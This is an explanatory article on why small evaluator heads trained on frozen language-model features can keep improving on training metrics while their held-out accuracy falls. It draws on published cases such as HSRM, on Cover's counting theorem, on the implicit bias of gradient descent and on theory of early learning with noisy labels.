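# Why a small evaluator trained on frozen features can lose test accuracy while its training metric keeps rising

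## What is an evaluator head, and which curves describe its training?

An evaluator head is a small trainable model that takes the internal activity of a large neural network as its input and returns a judgement, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a message carries an attack. The large network, called the backbone, has already been trained, and the builder of the head leaves it unchanged. The builder runs each input through the backbone once, stores the resulting vectors of numbers (the frozen features), and trains only the head on them. This takes little compute because a head may have two million adjustable numbers, or parameters, while its backbone has billions.

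The head can also fail in a way that is easy to miss, where its score on the training data keeps rising with each epoch (one pass through that data) while its accuracy on new cases peaks, sometimes very early, and then falls.

Suvo, Reza and Sabuj (2026) recorded a small example of this in radio engineering in *Residual-Calibrated Multimodal Spatiotemporal Learning for Future Beam Prediction*. Their main model uses camera frames, location and the previous beams to predict which of 56 beam labels will come next in a wireless dataset. They froze this model and trained a second, small head to adjust its predictions. During training, the head drew a beam according to its own probabilities and received a reward of 1 for the recorded beam and 0 for any other. The average training reward rose from 0.5557 to 0.6387 over 30 epochs. Accuracy on separate recording runs was highest after the first epoch,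 at 69.13%, and had fallen to 67.14% after the thirtieth.

Suvo and colleagues are cautious about the cause because they had only one run and because the reward scores a random draw, while accuracy scores the head's top choice. The curves are compatible with overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new data, but they do not prove it. Their head also predicts a beam rather than grading an answer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests true evaluators, heads that detect whether an AI agent has met malicious instructions planted in its input. It measures them by AUROC, the probability that a head scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). With the backbone Kimi-K3, AUROC on held-out data fell from 0.974 after one epoch to 0.953 after ten. However,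 the best number of epochs differed between backbones, and most of the heads stayed strong across several training lengths.

### The parts and their names

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Hidden states carry information about whether a statement or answer is true, which is why a small head that takes them as input can work.

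To train the head, the builder needs a label for each example. A label is a recorded verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", from a person, an answer key or another program. The loss is a single number that measures the mismatch between the head's scores and the labels, and gradient descent lowers it by changing the head's parameters in small steps. The builder saves copies of the head during training, called checkpoints, and eventually has to pick one.

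The builder trains the head on the training set, compares checkpoints and settings on the validation set, and measures final performance on the test set. Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, once a chosen measure on held-out data stops improving.

Validation and test results can differ widely. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes heads, attached to frozen language models, that choose among answers to medical questions. With one backbone, validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 56.1% between the first recipe and the last, but test accuracy rose only from 33.1% to 42.5%. The validation questions shared their answers with the training set, while the test questions came from a different distribution.

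"Evaluator head" is a descriptive term, and most papers use other names. "Probe" is common where researchers want to know what the hidden states contain. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for heads that predict whether a chain of reasoning ends in a right answer. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a head of under 10 million parameters that checks single reasoning steps. Probes can also grade writing. On the benchmark *JudgeBreak*, they picked the better of two texts 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best external judge. A head that chooses among finished answers is often called a "verifier" or "reward head". "Value" tends to mean a forecast about something unfinished. *Internal Value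 Functions* estimates from hidden states how likely a partial solution is to end correctly, and *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) measures the quality of its "value head" by AUROC.

### A real case: HSRM

The hidden-state reward model in *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, August 2026) illustrates all the parts. A language model writes several solutions to the same mathematics problem, and the head picks the one to submit.

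Li and Zhu used four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 as backbones, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each backbone generated 64 solutions to every training problem. Li and Zhu split the solutions into reasoning steps at line breaks and saved the last-layer hidden state of the token just before each break. With the smallest backbone, each saved state is a vector of 2,048 numbers. A solution is stored as at most 100 saved states, so the backbone does not have to run again during training.

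The head compresses each vector to 256 numbers and passes the sequence through a two-layer Transformer, a very small network of the same general type as the backbone. It then averages the outputs over the steps and converts the average into one score. The head has 2.12 million parameters for the smallest backbone and about 3.4 million for the largest.

Labels come from the final answer. A program compares it with the answer key, and a language model that can see the key reviews whatever the program could not confirm. For one problem, let $C$ be the set of solutions with the label "correct", $W$ the set with the label "incorrect", and $s_k$ the head's score for solution $k$. The loss is an average over all pairs of one solution from each set:

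$$L = \operatorname*{mean}_{c\in C,\; w\in W}\ \log\bigl(1+\exp(s_w-s_c)\bigr).$$

Each term in the loss compares one correct solution with one incorrect one. If their scores are equal, the term is log 2, about 0.69. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the term drops to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the term is 2.13. A problem whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect therefore contributes nothing. The choice of loss matters somewhat. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the pairwise loss with the smallest backbone led to a correct pick 85.93% of the time, compared with 83.91% for a loss computed on each solution separately.

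Li and Zhu hold back 20% of the problems, with all their solutions, for validation and early stopping. Splitting by solution would put attempts at the same problem in both the training and validation sets. When Subhnil and colleagues split 144,000 reasoning attempts that way, 97.6% of the validation attempts shared a problem with the training set. This raised the overall AUROC only slightly, from 0.814 to 0.817 with their smaller backbone, but it more than doubled the difference they measured between two kinds of failure.

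Training lasts up to 1,000 steps of eight problems each. GSM8K supplies 500 training problems, of which 100 are held back, so the full 1,000 steps amount to about 20 epochs. The competition set AIME supplies only 20 problems, so the same number of steps amounts to roughly 500 epochs, and the result depends heavily on when early stopping ends training.

For the final measurement, the backbone writes eight solutions to each new problem, and only the one the head scores highest counts. Across four benchmarks and four backbone sizes, HSRM matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads text in 15 of 16 settings. It came close to a 7-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K but trailed it on the harder benchmarks. Most of HSRM's performance seems to come from using hidden states. With the smallest backbone on GSM8K, a head of similar size that read only the solutions' text picked a correct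 solution 82.23% of the time, compared with 86.32% for the head that used hidden states.

HSRM's lead over simple methods that need no evaluator is smaller. Li and Zhu also tried rules such as taking the shortest solution or the one to which the backbone gave the highest probability, and compared HSRM with whichever rule turned out to be best in each setting. HSRM won 12 of those 16 comparisons, tied two and lost two, and eight of the wins were by less than a percentage point.

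### Four quantities that look like one

"The head is improving" can refer to any of four measurements, which differ in the data they use and in what they compare the head with.

| Quantity | Data | Compared with | In HSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Training | Labels, through the loss | The pairwise ranking loss |
| Training agreement | Training | Labels | Share of training pairs in which the solution with the label "correct" scores higher |
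| Label agreement | Unseen | Labels | The same share on validation problems |
| Held-out accuracy | Unseen | Ground truth | Share of new problems on which the head's pick is really correct |

Ground truth is the correct verdict, which may differ from the label. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) accordingly defines a reward model's accuracy as how often it orders pairs of outputs the same way the true reward does. Accuracy also depends on which questions and outputs are used, and a head can do well on one collection and badly on another. The builder rarely has the ground truth, so uses the most careful labels available.

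Two reasonable measures of held-out accuracy can change by very different amounts. When Li and Zhu let the 4-billion-parameter backbone reason at length before answering, and then restricted the head to hidden states from the answer, AUROC within each problem rose from 0.672 to 0.884, but the share of correct picks rose only from 86.33% to 87.00%. AUROC depends on how the head ranks all the solutions to a problem, while the pick depends only on which solution it ranks first.

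The training loss can improve without training agreement improving, because the loss depends on the size of each margin while agreement depends only on which item in a pair scores higher. Suppose a head ranks two pairs correctly by a margin of 0.1 and gets a third wrong by 3 points. The average loss is 1.45. If it instead gets all three wrong, two by 0.1 and one by 0.5, the loss falls to 0.82 while agreement drops from two out of three to zero. Real runs are rarely this extreme, but a milder version is common. Once every pair is in the right order, doubling all the scores still lowers the loss without changing any ranking.

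The same gap appears on unseen data, where rising loss can wrongly suggest that a model is getting worse. In *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a study of stigmatising language about stuttering, validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, but macro-F1, a score for agreement with the labels that gives each category equal weight, was highest at epoch 15. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models trained to carry out tasks. In 10 of 11 runs the first epoch had the lowest validation loss, yet the checkpoint with the best task success always came from epoch 3 or later. Both projects trained the large model itself instead of freezing it, so the timing may differ for heads. The distinction between loss and task performance still applies, so a rising validation loss alone is weak evidence that a head's verdicts are getting worse.

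Training agreement and label agreement separate when the head memorises, fitting the labels of individual examples without learning a rule that works on others. A head with millions of parameters can have enough capacity to do this even when the labels are nonsense. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small image network on handwritten digits after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. As training continued, the network's predictions on training images depended more and more on the specific wrong labels assigned to those images. On test images with freshly drawn wrong labels, this dependence stayed near zero because nothing in an image reveals which random error its label will have.

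Memorising training labels does not always harm test performance. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, gave random labels to the 1,400 car pictures in a training set of 7,000 images. They then tracked the error on new pictures of cats and dogs, which had correct labels in the training set. In a model with fixed features, that error eventually rose as the model fitted the car labels. In larger, deeper networks that could adjust all their layers, it hardly rose. An evaluator head on a frozen backbone is closer to the fixed-feature model, at least in that its features cannot change.

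That leaves label agreement and held-out accuracy, which are the same thing only if the labels are right. Suppose the verdict is yes or no, a share $r$ of the labels is wrong at random, and the head has true accuracy $a$. Its expected agreement with unseen labels is

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)r.$$

If a random 10% of labels are wrong, a head that is right 95% of the time agrees with 86% of the labels, and a head that is right 85% of the time agrees with 78%. A validation set with random errors therefore understates both heads' accuracy but still ranks them correctly. Training agreement can rank heads incorrectly, because a head that has memorised the errors agrees with all the training labels, while a perfect judge would agree with only 90%.

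Real label errors are often less random than this. The review stage in HSRM changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels, or 3.1%, and 7,650 of the changes turned "incorrect" into "correct", mostly for right answers in a notation that the checking program did not recognise. Subhnil and colleagues found correct answers labelled "incorrect" in their data because the model had written "true" where the key had "yes". Correcting those labels moved their AUROC by at most 0.004. But a head can learn an error that follows a pattern, and will then repeat it on new cases. If one label in ten is wrong in a pattern the head can detect from the features, a head that learns it can match every label in the validation set and still be wrong on one case in ten.

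## Why can a small head fit every training label?

A head's ability to fit the training labels depends on its size relative to the number of training examples, not relative to its backbone. HSRM's smallest head has only about an eighth of one percent as many parameters as its backbone, but on GSM8K it trains on at most 25,600 solutions, so it has at least 83 parameters per solution. On AIME it trains on 1,024 solutions and has about 2,070 parameters per solution. Solutions to the same problem also resemble each other, so the number of independent examples is lower than these counts.

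A head's parameter count is only a crude guide to which sets of labels it can reproduce. For the simplest kind of head, there is an exact answer.

### Counting the labellings a linear head can fit

A linear head multiplies each of $d$ features by a weight and adds up the results. Most heads also add a constant, which works like one extra feature. The head outputs "correct" if the sum is positive and "incorrect" if it is negative. With two possible labels, there are $2^p$ ways to label a set of $p$ training examples. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of these labellings a linear head can reproduce without error. Such labellings are called linearly separable, meaning that a flat surface divides the two groups of points.

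Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position: in any group of $d$ or fewer feature vectors, no vector is a weighted sum of the others. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let $C(p,d)$ be the number of separable labellings of $p$ points, and add one more point. For some of those labellings, a dividing surface can pass exactly through the new point. A tiny tilt then puts the point on either side, so each of these labellings turns into two. Every other labelling turns into one. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,d-1)$ labellings double. This gives

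$$C(p+1,d)=C(p,d)+C(p,d-1), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad C(p,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

A linear head with two features can fit all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. In general, a head with $d$ features can fit every labelling of up to $d$ points and exactly half the labellings of $2d$ points. It can fit every labelling of up to $d$ points because fitting $p$ labels means solving $p$ equations with $d$ adjustable weights, and if the feature vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists whenever $p$ is no larger than $d$.

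The hidden states of language models with around 8 billion parameters commonly have length $d = 4{,}096$. A linear head on these features can fit any labels on 4,096 examples, including random ones. With 8,192 examples, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. By Orhan's approximation for large numbers, that share falls from about 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400 and less than one in a quadrillion at 9,000.

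Fitting every label on 4,000 such examples is therefore no evidence that a linear head has learned anything. The training labels may also leave the verdict on a new example undetermined. Of the labellings that the head can fit, the share that would allow either verdict is $C(p,d-1)/C(p,d)$. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) call this ambiguous generalisation in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, the share is 100% for up to $p = 4{,}095$ training examples, 98% at 8,192, and about 11% at 40,960. In the ambiguous cases, the verdict depends on which of the many perfect fits training reaches.

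Real labels are not coin flips as this calculation assumes, and if the features carry the right answer, a linear head may separate far more than $2d$ examples. However, Häberle and Bölcskei point out that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. The number of separable labellings then cannot exceed $C(p,r)$, where $r$ is the number of independent directions that the feature vectors span. If hidden states of 4,096 numbers spanned only 500 directions, no linear head could fit every labelling of 501 examples. Häberle and Bölcskei therefore replace Cover's threshold of $2d$ with twice the smallest dimension spanned by any sizeable part of the data. In principle, slight departures from a low-dimensional structure can restore the full count, but the head then needs very large weights to use them.

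### What happens with real features

Researchers feared from the start that linear heads, or probes, with too many input features would overfit, which would make their scores meaningless. Partly for this reason and partly to save storage, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reduced the number of features given to probes on image networks. The early layers of Inception v3 produced a few million features per image, and a single probe would have taken gigabytes of storage, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe a fixed random subset of the features. For ResNet-50, they pooled each channel over the whole image, which cut the last block's output from 100,352 numbers to 2,048.

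Perfect fits are common with language model features. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on the frozen hidden states of six language models to detect properties such as sarcasm or hate speech. The training set was linearly separable in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer checked. Test accuracy varied much more. On the hate-speech data, the tuned probes reached between 74% and 79% at the best layer, depending on the model. A probe can fit perfectly because the features contain the answer or because there are nearly as many features as examples, and the training score is the same in both cases.

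*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) provides a clearer case of heads fitting their training labels without learning the task. Sion gave the language model Gemma-4-31B small symbolic mazes and recorded its hidden state, a vector of 5,376 numbers, just before it chose one of two branches. Sion then trained four heads on these states to pick one particular location in the maze from six candidates. They were right in 80% to 93% of the training mazes, but in only 24% to 31% of mazes from unseen families, where guessing would give 17%. The 2,625 training mazes came from only 226 families of closely related mazes. Sion later found that heads of this design could not reliably identify even locations named in the prompt, so much of the training score was probably memorisation.

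With a better design, more training data greatly improved accuracy on a control task, which Sion used to check that the head could read anything at all. The head had to identify the first location on the chosen branch from twelve candidates, where guessing gives 8%. Accuracy rose from 39.4% with about 218 training worlds to 62.1% with 421 and 75.2% with 852. After the data was extended further to 700 training families, accuracy reached 88.6% on families the head had never seen. But Sion's main question was whether hidden states reveal how the branch not chosen would continue, and on that question Sion found no detectable signal in the better-controlled test.

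Even 852 examples is far fewer than 5,376 features. Sion's head compares a hidden state with candidate labels, so Cover's formula does not apply to it exactly. But a linear head with that many features could have fitted arbitrary labels at all three of the smaller sizes. Held-out accuracy nearly doubled within this range, where a perfect training score could not have shown how well the head generalized.

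### Why the loss keeps falling after the last error is gone

HSRM's pairwise loss can keep falling after every pair is in the right order, and the same goes for a loss computed on each example separately. Write each label as $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and let $w$ be the weights and $x$ the features. The margin of an example is $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the verdict matches the label. The usual logistic loss for one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. At a margin of 1 it is 0.313. Doubling all the weights doubles the margin to 2 and cuts the loss to 0.127, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.018. No verdict has changed, but the head's stated probability for the label has gone from 73% to 98%. If every margin is positive, larger weights always lower the loss, so there is no best finite set of weights. (Adding a penalty on large weights creates one.)

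Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this process leads. For a linear head on separable data, and with small enough steps, the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin separator: the flat surface that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

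An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin, so as the weights grow, the examples closest to the dividing surface supply nearly all of the gradient. Their margins grow like $\log t$, so their loss falls like $e^{-\log t}=1/t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the leading term of the weights only doubles, while the training loss drops about a thousandfold. The direction of the weights converges much more slowly, with an error that typically shrinks as $1/\log t$. A head can therefore keep changing some of its predictions on new examples long after its training loss is close to zero.

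The maximum-margin separator fits every training label, including the wrong ones. The next section discusses whether the head learns the true pattern before it fits the wrong labels.

The result is fairly robust to the details of training. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge* (2023) extends it to large constant step sizes, where the loss may rise and fall during training. It also applies to HSRM's pairwise loss if the head is linear, because the difference between two scores is the weights applied to the difference between two feature vectors. The choice of optimiser matters more. In an example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam also separated the training data, but after two million epochs the direction of its weights still differed from the maximum-margin direction. For heads with several trainable layers, such as HSRM's small Transformer, the theorem is at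 best a guide.

If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, that example's loss grows like $\log t$, and eventually so does the total validation loss. Accuracy may improve at the same time. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, yet the validation error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They trained the whole network, so its features were improving too, which cannot happen with a frozen backbone.

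Soudry and colleagues concluded that builders should decide when to stop by watching the validation error rate and ignoring the validation loss. That is sound advice, but longer training can still do harm. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies data whose labels are partly random because they follow a logistic model. With suitable early stopping, the expected loss on new data approaches the best possible value, but it grows without limit as training continues to convergence. The error rate can also suffer. In this setting, early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples to come close to the best achievable error rate, while any method that fits every training label needs exponentially many.

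### Loss, accuracy and AUROC on five predictions

Validation loss can rise with little change in accuracy. In the forum thread *I tried to overfit, help me understand the results*, a student describes training only the last layer of an otherwise frozen image network for 500 epochs to tell cats from dogs. Training loss went down and validation loss went up, but accuracy fell only from 91% to 90.75%. The student had expected it to fall to 70% or worse.

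In an invented example, a head scores five new solutions, three of them correct, and labels any solution scoring above 0 "correct". The first column shows scores from an early checkpoint. The second column multiplies those scores by four, as if the weights had grown without changing direction. The third subtracts 1.5 from each early score, as if the head's constant had drifted.

| Solution | Truth | Early score | Four times as large | Lower by 1.5 |
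|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| B | Correct | 1 | 4 | −0.5 |
| C | Correct | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| D | Incorrect | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| E | Incorrect | −2 | −8 | −3.5 |
| **Average loss** | | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both changes raise the average loss by almost the same amount. When the scores grow, none of the five verdicts change, and nearly all the loss comes from C, where the head is now wrong with great confidence. When the scores drop, B falls below the threshold and accuracy drops from four out of five to three.

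AUROC does not change in either case because the order of the scores stays the same. The head always ranks the correct solution above the incorrect one in five of the six possible pairs, the exception being C and D. The head with the lower scores ranks solutions as well as before, and lowering the threshold to −1.5 would bring its accuracy back to 80%. A head used only to pick the best of several solutions, as in HSRM, would not need that correction because A scores highest in every column.

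For a linear head, growing weights and a drifting constant term can raise the test loss, and the drift can also lower accuracy at a fixed threshold. Only a change in the direction of the weights can lower AUROC. When AUROC on the same held-out cases falls during training, as it did for the prompt-injection heads on Kimi-K3, the head has become worse at ranking those cases, and moving the threshold will not fix that.

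## Why does test accuracy rise first and fall later?

A linear head that can separate its training examples will eventually fit all their labels, including the wrong ones. Before that, it often classifies most of the mislabelled examples correctly. This happens because each step of gradient descent sums corrections from all the examples. When many examples share a pattern, their corrections reinforce one another, so the head learns the pattern quickly. A random label error belongs to a single example, so the head usually takes much longer to fit it.

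For a linear head trained on squared error, simple formulas describe the whole course of training.

### How fast a head learns each direction

Suppose the labels are numerical ratings $y$ and the head predicts them as $w\cdot x$, a weighted sum of the features. The loss is half the mean squared difference between prediction and rating over $n$ training examples. The principal components of the features are directions along which the features are uncorrelated. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the training examples along direction $i$. A direction is strong if the examples vary a lot along it (large $\lambda_i$) and weak if they barely vary.

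Along these axes, each weight changes independently of the others. Let $\hat w_i$ be the weight that fits the training ratings best. With small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\lambda_i(\hat w_i-w_i),\qquad\text{so from a start at zero}\qquad w_i(t)=\bigl(1-e^{-\lambda_i t}\bigr)\,\hat w_i .$$

The fitted share of a direction, $1-e^{-\lambda_i t}$, depends only on its variance $\lambda_i$ and the time $t$, which is the number of steps times the step size. A direction with variance 1 is half fitted at $t=0.69$, and one with variance 0.01 at $t=69$.

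*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) uses this solution to predict both training and test error over time. Each best-fitting weight is the true weight plus an error from noise in the ratings. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the error in weight $i$ has variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$, so the variance is largest in the weakest directions.

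On a new case, the head multiplies this error by the feature, which is small in a weak direction. If new cases have the same variances as the training examples, the smaller feature offsets the larger error, and every fully fitted direction adds the same amount, $\sigma^2/n$, to the variance of the head's score. One direction adds little, but a hidden state may have thousands. If most of them are weak, the head picks up most of the label noise late in training.

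### A worked example

Suppose a builder has 200 solutions, each with a noisy quality rating. The true rating is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. The noise has a variance of 4, so 31% of the ratings have the wrong sign. One direction in the features equals the true rating, so it has a variance of 1. Another 100 directions are unrelated to correctness and have a variance of 0.01 each. The head labels a solution "correct" if its score is above zero.

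**The signal.** The weight on the useful direction grows as $a(t)=1-e^{-t}$. (This leaves out a small error with variance $4/200=0.02$.)

**The noise.** Each weak direction adds $4/200=0.02$ to the variance of the score when fully fitted, so the 100 directions together add 2. At time $t$ the head has reached only the share $1-e^{-0.01t}$ of each weight, and variance goes with the square of the weights:

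$$V(t)=2\,\bigl(1-e^{-0.01t}\bigr)^2 .$$

**Accuracy.** A correct new solution gets a score of $a$ plus noise with variance $V$, and the verdict is right if the total is positive. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this happens with probability

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt V}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. By symmetry, the same holds for incorrect solutions.

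**Training error.** At the start all scores are zero, so the mean squared error is the mean squared rating, $1+4=5$. The head has 101 weights and can therefore absorb only 101 of the 200 independent pieces of noise. The other 99 leave a permanent error of $99\times4/200=1.98$. The weak directions account for 2 of the initial error and the useful direction for 1.02. These two parts shrink as training goes on:

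$$E(t)=1.98+2e^{-0.02t}+1.02e^{-2t}.$$

At $t=3$, $a$ is 0.95 and $\sqrt V$ is 0.04, so the signal is about 23 times the typical noise. By $t=100$, $V$ has risen to 0.80 and this ratio has fallen to 1.12. At $t=300$, $V$ is 1.81 and the ratio is 0.74. The table also shows how often the head's score and the rating have the same sign, on the training set and on new cases with equally noisy ratings.

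| Time $t$ | Training error | Training agreement | Label agreement on new cases | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.87 | 69% | 69% | 100% |
| 100 | 2.25 | 77% | 64% | 87% |
| 300 | 1.985 | 79% | 60% | 77% |

At $t=3$ the head is almost always right. It disagrees with 31% of the training ratings, mostly because those ratings are wrong. Further training raises its agreement with the training ratings by ten percentage points but lowers its test accuracy by 23 points. Its agreement with the ratings of new cases falls along with accuracy, as it must when rating errors are random.

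Overtraining looks worse in squared error on new cases than in accuracy. Measured against noisy ratings, the squared error is about 4.0 at $t=3$ and 5.8 at $t=300$. A head that always outputs zero has an error of only 5.0, even though it can only guess and the overtrained head is still right 77% of the time.

To convert these times into epochs, suppose the builder uses batches of ten solutions and a step size of 0.1. Each epoch then has 20 steps and adds 2 to $t$. The head's test accuracy is almost perfect after the first epoch, still above 99% after 15, and down to 87% after 50. A strong useful direction can therefore produce a very early peak like that of the radio-beam head, which did best after one epoch, although that peak may have had other causes.

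### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the training examples have the same variances as new cases. In a real sample of 200, some weak directions vary even less than they do in new cases, so the weights fitted to them are too large for new cases. Advani and Saxe's formula for a fully trained head accounts for this. With $\alpha$ examples per weight and $\alpha$ above 1, the extra squared error on new cases is $\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)$. Here $\alpha$ is about 1.98, so the extra error is about 4.1, roughly twice the example's value, and accuracy eventually falls to about 69%.

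The formula also shows that overtraining is worst when the number of examples is close to the number of weights, because $\alpha-1$ is then close to zero. With fewer examples than weights, the training data do not vary in some directions. Gradient descent never changes the weights in those directions, so their initial values stay in the head. Advani and Saxe therefore recommend small initial weights when data are scarce.

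Cleaner labels allow longer training, but not by much. In a direction with true weight $w^*$, squared error on new cases is lowest at

$$t=\frac1{\lambda}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n\lambda w^{*2}}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For the useful direction in the example, the best time is $\ln 51$, or about 3.9. If the noise variance were a hundred times smaller, it would be about 8.5. For the 100 irrelevant directions, the best time is zero because their true weights are zero. But all directions train for the same length of time, so any stopping point is a compromise between them.

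The rise and fall also depend on the truth lying in a direction with higher variance than the irrelevant directions. If the truth lay in a direction with variance 0.01 and the 100 irrelevant directions had variance 1, accuracy would be 51% at $t=3$, 67% at $t=100$ and 75% at $t=300$, so stopping early would lower accuracy. If all 101 directions had the same variance, signal and noise would grow at the same rate, and accuracy would be 76% throughout training. Rescaling the features to equal variance along these axes before training can therefore remove the early peak.

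Whether a backbone represents correctness along a strong direction has to be tested, and probably varies by backbone and task. This may be one reason the best number of epochs for the prompt-injection heads varied with the backbone.

### The same order with yes-or-no labels

Most evaluator heads learn from verdicts instead of ratings, using a logistic loss. With this loss, the directions no longer train independently, but they are still learned in a similar order. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a linear classifier on artificial data.

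The data form two clouds of points in $p$ dimensions, one centred on a vector $v$ of length 1 and the other on $-v$. Each point deviates randomly from its centre, with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ in every dimension. Over thousands of dimensions, these deviations add up to a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt p$ from the centre, much larger than the distance of 2 between the two centres. A point's true label is the cloud it belongs to. With probability $\Delta$, a coin toss replaces this label. Half the tosses give the true label anyway, so the share of wrong labels is $\Delta/2$.

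Write each label as $y_i=1$ or $0$, and let $q_i$ be the head's probability that the label is 1. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\,(q_i-y_i).$$

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. Each example pulls the weights towards its features if its label is 1 and away from them if its label is 0. The strength of the pull is $|q_i-y_i|$, the gap between the head's probability and the recorded label.

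Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. At the start, the head gives every example a probability near 0.5, so every example pulls with a strength of about 0.5. Along $v$, the correctly labelled examples contribute $0.8\times0.5=0.40$ in the right direction and the wrongly labelled ones contribute $0.2\times0.5=0.10$ in the wrong direction, so the head moves towards predicting the true labels.

As the head improves, its predictions move closer to the correct labels and further from the wrong ones, so the correct labels' pull weakens and the wrong labels' pull grows. Once the head gives every example's true class a probability of 80%, both groups contribute 0.16 and the pulls along $v$ cancel. At 95%, the correct labels would contribute 0.04 and the wrong ones 0.19.

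The head can fit the wrong labels without pointing against $v$, because each example also has its own deviation from the centre. In high dimensions, these deviations are almost at right angles to one another, so the head can use one example's deviation to change its output on that example with little effect on the others. When the pulls along $v$ balance, each wrongly labelled example pulls the head along its own deviation with a strength of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a correctly labelled one, and the head begins to memorise the wrong labels.

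The theorem has three parts. It applies when $\sigma$ is small enough and $p/n$ lies between $1-\Delta/2$ and 1, and the probability that all three parts hold approaches 1 as $n$ and $p$ grow:

1. **Early learning.** Up to some step $T$, every update has a correlation of at least 1/6 with $v$. Over this period, the share of mislabelled training examples that the head assigns to their true class rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%.
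2. **A shift in the gradient.** Between the start and step $T$, the pulls of correctly labelled examples become weaker on average, and those of wrongly labelled examples become stronger.
3. **Memorisation.** If training continues without end, the head fits every training label, including all the wrong ones.

The proof of the third part uses the same count of separable labellings as Cover's theorem. If every label is set by a coin toss, $\Delta$ is 1 and the condition becomes $p>n/2$, which is Cover's threshold. With 20% wrong labels, $\Delta$ is 0.4 and the proof requires $p>0.8n$. A head with 4,096 features meets this condition with fewer than 5,120 examples.

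Liu and colleagues saw the same sequence in a deep image network trained on photographs with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first assigned many of the mislabelled photographs to their true class and later memorised the wrong labels. They used this finding to design a penalty against memorisation.

### How much does accuracy have to fall?

The 2020 theorem describes verdicts on training examples. Verdicts on the mislabelled examples go from almost all right to all wrong. But new cases have their own deviations, and the theorem does not establish a minimum drop in accuracy on them.

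In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) supply much of what is missing. They also study two clouds, random label flips and a linear head with logistic loss, but they allow strong and weak directions. In one simulation, they trained a head with 3,888 features on 972 examples, flipping each label with 10% probability. Error on new cases fell and then rose as the head approached a perfect fit.

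The proofs compare excess error, how far a classifier's error rate is above that of the best possible classifier. If the variances shrink quickly enough from one direction to the next, gradient descent stopped at a suitable time reduces excess error at the fastest rate that any method can guarantee. For variances proportional to $1/i^2$, that rate is $n^{-2/3}$, so 100 times as much data reduces excess error by a factor of about 22.

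Heads that fit every label do much worse. When the number of features is about $n\log n$, the excess error of any such linear head is at least a constant times $1/\log n$. This lower bound shrinks by only 40% as $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With enough data, test error must therefore rise at some point between the best stopping time and a perfect fit.

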